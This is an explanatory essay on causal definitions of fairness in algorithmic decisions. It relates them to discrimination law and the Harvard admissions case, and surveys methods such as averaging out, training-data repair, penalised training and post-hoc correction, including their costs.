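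Legal tests for discrimination match causal definitions only approximately. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, explain that courts typically ask whether the outcome would have been different "but for" the protected attribute, which is a question about potential outcomes. But under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, a worker can also establish a violation by showing that sex was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision without it. Intent also matters, so a lender that based its decisions on postcode in order to exclude minority applicants would be treating them worse because of their race, even though race has no direct effect on those decisions.

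A lack of intent to harm can also protect the decision-maker. Massachusetts once gave military veterans, over 98% of whom were men, an absolute preference for many public jobs. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the preference under the Constitution because the state had not adopted it to harm women.

Disparate impact dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma for its better jobs, although it had not shown that the diploma was related to job performance. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding any intent to discriminate.

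Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by identifying an equally useful alternative that causes less disparity and that the employer refuses to adopt. Most causal definitions have no equivalent of this last step, because they classify a covariate as acceptable or not regardless of what could replace it.

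Federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed such rules from its regulations for organisations that receive federal funds. Neither step changed the text of Title VII, and workers can still bring their own cases under it.

European Union law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, on equal treatment of men and women at work, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on grounds of sex than another person in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination means that an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it.

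"Direct" means something different in discrimination law than in a causal diagram. In *Dekker* (1990), the European Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination. A causal diagram would show pregnancy as a mediator, and an analyst who held it fixed would find no direct effect of sex.

### The personal rating at Harvard

The dispute over Harvard's admissions shows how much can depend on one covariate. Harvard's staff gave each applicant several ratings, including a personal rating for qualities such as kindness and courage. They based the personal rating on essays, references and interviews. Asian American applicants had stronger academic ratings than white applicants on average, but weaker personal ratings. In 2014, Students for Fair Admissions sued, alleging among other things that Harvard discriminated against Asian Americans.

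The group's expert, the economist Peter Arcidiacono, left the personal rating out of his preferred model because he believed race influenced it. In a later academic version of the analysis, he and two co-authors estimated that Asian Americans' admission rate would have been 19% higher without the penalty they faced. For an applicant with a 5% chance, that is about 1 percentage point. Harvard's expert, the economist David Card, included the rating because it contained information about applicants that the other variables lacked. He found no statistically significant effect of being Asian American on admission.

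Arcidiacono and Card disagreed about more than the personal rating. Arcidiacono excluded recruited athletes, the children of alumni and some other favoured applicants, whereas Card included them. Card also controlled for more variables, such as parents' occupations. Arcidiacono and his co-authors report that adding the personal rating to their model removed less than half of the penalty.

A hypothetical college shows why the data could not settle the argument about the rating. It gives a high personal rating to 20% of Asian American applicants and 30% of white applicants with the same academic record. Regardless of race, it admits 20% of applicants with a high rating and 5% of the others, so it admits 8% of the Asian American applicants and 9.5% of the white applicants. The estimated gap is −1.5 percentage points in a model that omits the rating and zero in a model that includes it. If the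 ratings differ because staff marked Asian Americans down for their race, −1.5 points is the effect of that discrimination. If they differ because the groups' essays and references differed, the staff did not discriminate and zero is correct. The ratings could also differ for both reasons, in which case neither estimate is correct.

Resolving this therefore requires evidence about how staff produced the ratings. The district court considered models with and without the rating, and in 2019 it found no intentional discrimination against Asian Americans. It thought differences in the material staff received, such as teachers' references, probably explained most of the gap in personal ratings. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2020. But the references themselves may have been biased, so the finding is stronger evidence that Harvard's staff were fair than that the whole process was.

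The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023 without deciding which expert was right about including the personal rating. It held that the university's open use of race in admissions was unlawful, partly because its goals were too vague to measure and its programme had no clear end point.

### Who should decide

Researchers mostly agree that statistics cannot choose the covariates, but they assign the choice to different people. Nabi and Shpitser call it a "domain specific issue" and use human intuition as their standard. In *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), the model's builders decide. Plečko and Bareinboim expect social consensus and legal requirements to settle it, and Jackson and colleagues want the list of allowable covariates to be open to the people it affects.

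Chockler and Halpern offer the most detailed procedure for deciding which variables to allow. A bank asks a regulator to allow certain variables and must show a business need for each. It must also disclose all its inputs and how it computes them. If someone later complains, the regulator can test how the decision would change if a variable were no longer allowed, and critics can challenge the regulator's choice in court. The choice is still not easy. In one example, taken from Kleinberg and colleagues, a state government prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because such people have done well in the past, although the preference disadvantages Black applicants.

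The strongest reason to involve an outsider is that a decision-maker who controls the list of legitimate covariates can always pass the fairness test by including every input except the protected attribute. Model builders who work for the bank have the same incentive. The list should also be made public before anyone calculates a gap, so that neither the decision-maker nor its critics can choose covariates to suit their case.

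### Covariates shaped by past injustice

A common objection is that a covariate should not excuse a disparity if the covariate is itself a product of injustice. Black men in North Carolina had fewer diplomas partly because the state had given them inferior, segregated schools. If an auditor compares only men with the same education, the result leaves out the harm those schools did. The same objection applies to prior convictions where police have stopped one group more readily, and to the lender's use of income where employers have discriminated.

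If a lender did not cause the earlier injustice that made its applicants' incomes differ by race, that is a good reason not to accuse it of racial prejudice over the difference. But this does not mean the lender may use income however it likes, because a lending rule based on income can pass on a disadvantage that the applicants are not to blame for either.

A second reply is that some covariates matter whatever their history. A hospital cannot hire an untrained surgeon, even if discrimination kept her out of medical school. Ignoring her lack of training would harm patients, and the better remedy is to open the medical school to her. This argument is convincing for surgical training but much less so for the power company's diploma requirement, which the company had never shown to be relevant to the work. A history of discrimination behind a covariate is therefore a reason to demand better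 evidence that the covariate is needed and to look harder for alternatives.

A more modest standard is that a decision-maker should not worsen an inherited disparity. Binkyte and colleagues propose comparing the total effect of a protected attribute on an algorithm's predictions with its effect on the earlier human decisions. If the disparity is wider in the predictions, the algorithm has added to it. But an algorithm can meet this standard and still reproduce unfairness in the human decisions.

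An auditor can accept any of these replies and still report the disparity. In the lender's case, a report could give the gap as −26 points overall and −18 among people with similar incomes. To defend the 18 points, the lender would have to justify its use of postcode. The other 8 points are due to differences in income. Whether the lender should do anything about them depends on how well income predicts repayment and whether another measure would predict it as well with a smaller gap.

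## Building the condition into a decision rule, and what it costs

A company that has decided which covariates are allowable may want a model to make its future decisions. It will usually train the model on past decisions, and if those depended on sex, the model can learn the same bias. Deleting sex from the training data is often not enough to prevent this.

### How a covariate absorbs the effect of a deleted attribute

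Suppose managers rated their past staff according to

Y = 2X − 3A,

where X is a score from 1 to 9 on a skills test. Women therefore got 3 points less than men with the same score. Each score is equally common, and women's share falls steadily from 90% of the people who scored 1 to 10% of those who scored 9. A regression of A on X then has a slope of −0.1.

If the company deletes A and regresses the ratings on the score alone, the score gets a weight of

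2 + (−3) × (−0.1) = 2.3.

The extra 0.3 is omitted-variable bias. A high score now predicts a good rating partly because people with high scores are more likely to be men.

Because this model uses only X, its predictions are independent of A given X, whatever weight it gives the score. Checking for conditional independence therefore cannot show that 2.3 is too high.

The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed a remedy in 2011, which is to fit the model with the attribute and then average it out. In this example the company would:

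1. Fit the ratings on both X and A, which recovers 2X − 3A.
2. Predict each applicant's rating once as a woman and once as a man, ignoring their actual sex.
3. Average the two predictions with the same weights for everyone. With equal weights, this gives 2X − 1.5.

| Model | Prediction | Average gap, women minus men | Typical error against past ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted with sex | 2X − 3A | −8.3 | 0 |
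| Sex deleted | 2.3X − 3 | −6.1 | 1.3 |
| Sex averaged out | 2X − 1.5 | −5.3 | 1.5 |

The remaining gap of −5.3 is due to differences in test scores. Deleting sex looks more accurate than averaging it out only because accuracy is measured against the biased ratings. The averaged model's predictions are 1.5 points above women's past ratings and 1.5 below men's, which together equal the managers' 3-point bias. Some loss of measured accuracy is therefore a sign that a method is working.

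Averaging out relies on the −3 being an effect of sex and not of something the records omit, such as experience.

Averaging also works less well when the score's effect on ratings differs by sex. Suppose each point on the test had raised men's ratings by 3 and women's by 1. Averaging gives everyone a weight of 2, which matches neither group's past ratings. Edström and colleagues prove more generally that, for continuous attributes such as age, a predictor can ignore the attribute and keep a covariate's original influence only if the two do not interact.

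### Repairing the training data

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, leave the learning algorithm alone and change the data. Their method has four steps:

1. The user sorts the variables other than the protected attribute and the outcome into admissible and inadmissible ones.
2. The program divides the records into strata with the same admissible values.
3. Within each stratum, it adds or deletes records until the outcome is independent of the protected attribute and the inadmissible variables.
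4. The user trains an ordinary model on the repaired data.

The simplest version of the third step, called *independent coupling*, gives every group in a stratum the stratum's overall success rate. Suppose an employer has two posts, the hiring rate for each is 20 percentage points lower for women than for men, and the post applied for is an admissible covariate.

| Post | Women hired | Men hired | Rate for both after repair |
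|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 of 100 (40%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 56% |
| Hard | 80 of 400 (20%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24% |

The repaired data satisfy conditional independence, but the effect of the post now includes part of the effect of sex. Before the repair, choosing the hard post lowered the rate by 20 points for applicants of either sex. After the repair, it lowers the rate by 32 points, because most of its applicants were women, whom the employer disfavoured. Averaging out sex would instead give rates of 50% and 30%, keeping the difference at 20 points.

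Making as few changes as possible can be worse. The smallest repair that only deletes records would remove 33 rejected women at the easy post and 25 hired men at the hard one. This brings the hiring rates to about 60% at the easy post and 20% at the hard one, so the rate is now 40 percentage points lower at the hard post.

Salimi and colleagues tested their method on the Adult income data, treating marital status as inadmissible and variables such as education, occupation and working hours as admissible. They note that the income field records household income for married people and that the data contain more married men than married women, so men's advantage looks larger than it is. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard in general, but the program can work on each stratum separately, and the repair took 12 to 40 seconds on 48,000 records.

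One version of the repair removed almost half of the measured discrimination while lowering accuracy by only 1 percentage point. Salimi and colleagues also found that their repairs improved fairness about as much as deleting sex and marital status did, with much higher accuracy. They attribute the higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately. An exact repair by independent coupling would not have this advantage over deletion, because it preserves the relationship between the admissible variables and the outcome, which is the same relationship a model would learn if sex and marital status were deleted.

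Some dependence on sex remained after training, though it was usually not statistically significant. A repair guarantees a fair model only if the model learns the repaired data well. For instance, if the true relationship with education is curved, a model that fits a straight line may still use sex to correct its errors.

### Penalising the direct effect during training

In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Di Stefano, Hickey and Vasileiou add a penalty to the quantity that the model minimises during training:

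(1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × fairness penalty,

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Their penalty is based on the controlled direct effect, the effect of changing the attribute with the covariates fixed. They calculate it as follows:

1. Estimate each person's propensity score b, the probability of being a woman given the covariates.
2. Regress the past outcomes on b and A. The part that depends on A estimates the direct effect.
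3. Construct a fair target by taking half of that effect away from one group and giving half to the other.
4. At each round of training, run the same regression on the model's current predictions. Penalise any dependence on A, and any slope in b steeper than the fair target's.

For the managers' ratings, b = 1 − 0.1X, so the regression in the second step gives 20 − 20b − 3A and the fair target is 18.5 − 20b. The model that omits sex predicts 20 − 23b and incurs a penalty because its slope is too steep. Changing the slope to −20 returns the weight on the test score to 2.

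The part of the penalty that concerns A adds little here. The model receives only the covariates, so if the propensity scores are right, its predictions cannot depend on sex among people with the same score. The correction comes from the limit on the slope, which applies in only one direction. If the managers had favoured women by 3 points, deleting sex would have lowered the weight on the test score to 1.7, and the penalty would not have corrected that.

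The researchers tested the method on the Adult data and on a private dataset of 71,809 bank customers, where the protected attribute was whether the customer was over or under 50. The table compares training with no penalty and training with the strongest penalty. For the bank customers, performance is measured by precision, the share of approved customers who would repay.

| Data and model | Performance | Overall gap between groups |
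|---|---|---|
| Adult, boosted decision trees | 85% → 83% | 10 → 6 points |
| Adult, logistic regression | 82% → 81% | 9 → 7 points |
| Bank customers, boosted decision trees | 96% → 89% | 28 → 9 points |
| Bank customers, logistic regression | 86% → 85% | 5 → 4 points |

The bank's larger reduction came with a rise in the share of approved customers who would default, from 4% to 11%. The gap in the last column includes effects through the covariates, which the definition permits, as well as the direct effect that the method is meant to remove. A smaller overall gap is therefore only indirect evidence that the direct effect has gone.

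### Fitting under a path-specific constraint

Nabi and Shpitser treat fairness as a constraint on the fitted model. The analyst chooses the unfair paths from the attribute to the outcome, sets a maximum for the effect along them, and picks the model within that limit that best fits the past data. A new applicant still comes from the original, unfair distribution, so the analyst averages the prediction over any covariates whose distribution the constraint changed. One drawback of the method is that this averaging discards information about the applicant.

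Limiting an unfair path does not by itself protect the fair ones. If the company limits the direct effect of sex on ratings to 0.5 points, the best-fitting model has a coefficient of −0.5 for sex and 2.25 for the test score. If it sets the limit at zero, the test score's coefficient returns to 2.3, the same as when sex is left out of the model.

Edström and colleagues observed this in a simulation. The outcome fell by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute and rose by 1 for each unit of either of two covariates, both positively correlated with the attribute. When they heavily penalised a neural network for using the attribute, the weights on the two covariates dropped from about 1 to about 0.5 each.

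Their 2026 method, *fair tuning*, prevents this by adding a second penalty. They first train an unconstrained network, then adjust a copy of it, penalising:

- differences from the original predictions,
- any response to the protected attribute,
- changes in the response to the permitted covariates.

In the simulation, strengthening the two fairness penalties together reduced both kinds of unfairness, except when the outcome was the product of the attribute and the two covariates. No predictor can satisfy both requirements in that case.

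They also applied fair tuning to the COMPAS data on reoffending, with race, sex and age as protected attributes and prior offences and the current charge as permitted covariates. With one exception, the constrained models all predicted reoffending less well than the unconstrained one, by a similar amount. Fair tuning with the stronger penalty best preserved the influence of the permitted covariates, but left slightly more direct influence from the protected attributes.

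The exception was a simplified form of averaging out, which replaces the attribute with a single typical value. For race and sex the researchers used the most common value, so the model treated everyone as an African-American man. It did poorly on one of the three measures of predictive performance. This is only weak evidence against averaging out itself, because the full method would average predictions over every combination of race and sex.

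### Correcting predictions after training

A company that buys a model may be unable to retrain it. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) adjust the predictions instead. They assume that each person has an underlying ability that is independent of the protected attribute, and that ability and the attribute both affect the recorded covariates. Under this causal model, they prove that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to conditional independence given ability.

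The method divides people into bands of similar estimated ability. Within each band, it ranks each person's prediction among those for their own group, then averages the predictions at that rank across all groups. If the middle-ranked woman in a band has a predicted grade of 58 and the middle-ranked man has 64, and the groups are equally large, both get 61.

The researchers predicted the first-year grades of Black and white US law students. The table compares three methods with an unadjusted model. Unfairness is the average squared distance between the two groups' distributions of predictions at the same estimated ability.

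| Method | Increase in error | Unfairness remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from estimated ability alone | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Equalise the groups' overall predictions | 5.2% | 8.8% |
| Equalise predictions within ability bands | 5.4% | 0.9% |

These results depend on how ability is estimated. When the researchers used a neural network instead of a causal model to estimate it, equalising within bands left 20% of the unfairness, although it hardly increased the error. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge that bias may persist if the estimate of ability is entangled with race. The method also uses each student's race to adjust their prediction, which discrimination law may not allow.

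For the ideal versions of the predictors, a partial correction that averages the original and fully corrected predictions equally leaves a quarter of the unfairness and adds only a quarter as much squared error as full correction. The guaranteed limit on unfairness falls roughly as the inverse cube root of the sample size, so making it ten times smaller takes about a thousand times as much data.

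### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler, Shroff and Goel argue that causal constraints have a cost beyond lost accuracy. They consider a college with a fixed number of places and stakeholders who value each admission at

probability of graduating if admitted + λ (if the applicant belongs to a target group),

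where λ here measures how much a stakeholder values diversity. It can be zero or any positive number. The stakeholders thus disagree about diversity but agree on how to rank applicants within a group. A policy is *strongly Pareto dominated* if some other policy, with no more places, is better in the eyes of every stakeholder.

| Definition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual predictive parity | Among rejected applicants, the same share of each group would have graduated if admitted | Dominated in some common cases |
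| Counterfactual equalised odds | Equal admission rates among those who would graduate if admitted, and among those who would not | Almost always dominated |
| Conditional principal fairness | Equal admission rates among applicants with the same chosen covariates and the same outcomes if admitted and if rejected | Almost always dominated |
| Counterfactual fairness | The same chance of admission if the applicant's race had been different | Almost always dominated |
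| Path-specific fairness | The same chance if race had been different along the unfair paths only | Almost always dominated |

"Almost always" is used in a technical sense here. Exceptions exist, but they require an exact coincidence in the distribution of applicants. Counterfactual equalised odds is the simplest example. An undominated policy has one cut-off per group on the value of admitting an applicant. With two groups, the number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among those who would graduate already determine both cut-offs, so the rates among those who would not graduate match only by coincidence.

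The researchers illustrate the theorem with 100,000 simulated applicants. In the simulation, race affects educational opportunities, which affect both preparation for college and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. For each of the five definitions, the researchers find the best policy that satisfies it. In every case, another policy would produce more graduates and more students from the target group.

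Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result, since it forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability. So did path-specific fairness when the researchers counted only the path through opportunities and test scores as unfair. To see why, suppose there are only high and low scores, and that a Black applicant with a high score has the best chance of admission, 90%. If she had been white, she might have had either score, perhaps a high one with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.2. Fairness requires

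0.9 = 0.8 × (chance for white high scorers) + 0.2 × (chance for white low scorers).

Neither chance can exceed 0.9, so both must equal 0.9. A Black applicant with a low score might also have had either score if she had been white, so her chance must be 0.9 too. If the college has places for only 20% of applicants, everyone's chance must be 0.2.

This lottery theorem assumes that the definition holds for every combination of recorded covariates and that any score is possible after a change of race. If being white would have raised every applicant's score by exactly 10 points, cut-offs 10 points apart would satisfy the definition. The researchers think such uniform effects are rare. If the college also records age, and race does not affect it, the college can select by age under the theorem but still not by test score.

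### What applies to conditional independence

Conditional independence given allowable covariates is not one of the five definitions, and it does not require a lottery. If the test score is allowable, the college can admit everyone above a common cut-off. The lottery theorem also allows this cut-off when only the direct path from race to admission is unfair, because it then requires only that applicants with the same score have the same chance of admission.

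A common cut-off can even be undominated. Suppose that the chance of graduating always rises with score, and that at the cut-off it is 60% for applicants from the target group and 65% for the others. The policy is then best for a stakeholder who values diversity at 0.05. If the percentages were reversed, the college could replace some of the other applicants near the cut-off with applicants from the target group. This would increase both diversity and the number of graduates, so every stakeholder would prefer it.

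Conditional independence is more likely to worsen admissions decisions if the college uses information beyond the allowable covariates. Suppose the college must admit the same share of applicants from each race within arts and within science, but may otherwise consider test scores. To meet both requirements, it might admit a Black arts applicant with a 50% chance of graduating and reject a Black science applicant with a 70% chance. If the places are interchangeable, swapping the two would increase the expected number of graduates without changing the racial mix. All the stakeholders would favour the swap, but it would make admission rates unequal between races in both subjects. The reasoning behind the dominance theorem therefore often applies to conditional independence, although the theorem does not cover it.

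### Should the stakeholders' preferences be taken as given?

Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest dropping the constraints and choosing the policy with the best expected consequences, with any preference for diversity included in the objective. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate the effects of decisions and to find out what people prefer.

More fundamentally, the theorem covers only preferences about who gets in. The value of a policy is a sum over the people it admits, which cannot express the view that two applicants with the same record should be treated alike, because that view concerns two decisions at once. Someone who holds it might accept fewer graduates in return for equal treatment, and would not be among the stakeholders who unanimously reject the fair policy.

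Many of the preferred alternatives have also been unlawful for US colleges since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against Harvard, because they generally use race to decide between applicants with the same test score.

The theorem also does not quantify the loss. It can be severe, as in the lottery, but a policy counts as dominated even if an alternative would produce only one more graduate in a decade.

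These replies are convincing when someone defends a constraint as equal treatment, but much weaker when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group, because a policy that leaves the group with fewer places and fewer graduates fails to achieve that aim.

The estimated benefits can themselves be biased. If the company with the biased managers valued each hire by the predicted rating, 2X − 3A, it would value a woman at 3 points less than an equally skilled man. A stakeholder who wanted only to undo the managers' bias would have to set λ at 3, and would appear willing to sacrifice quality for diversity.
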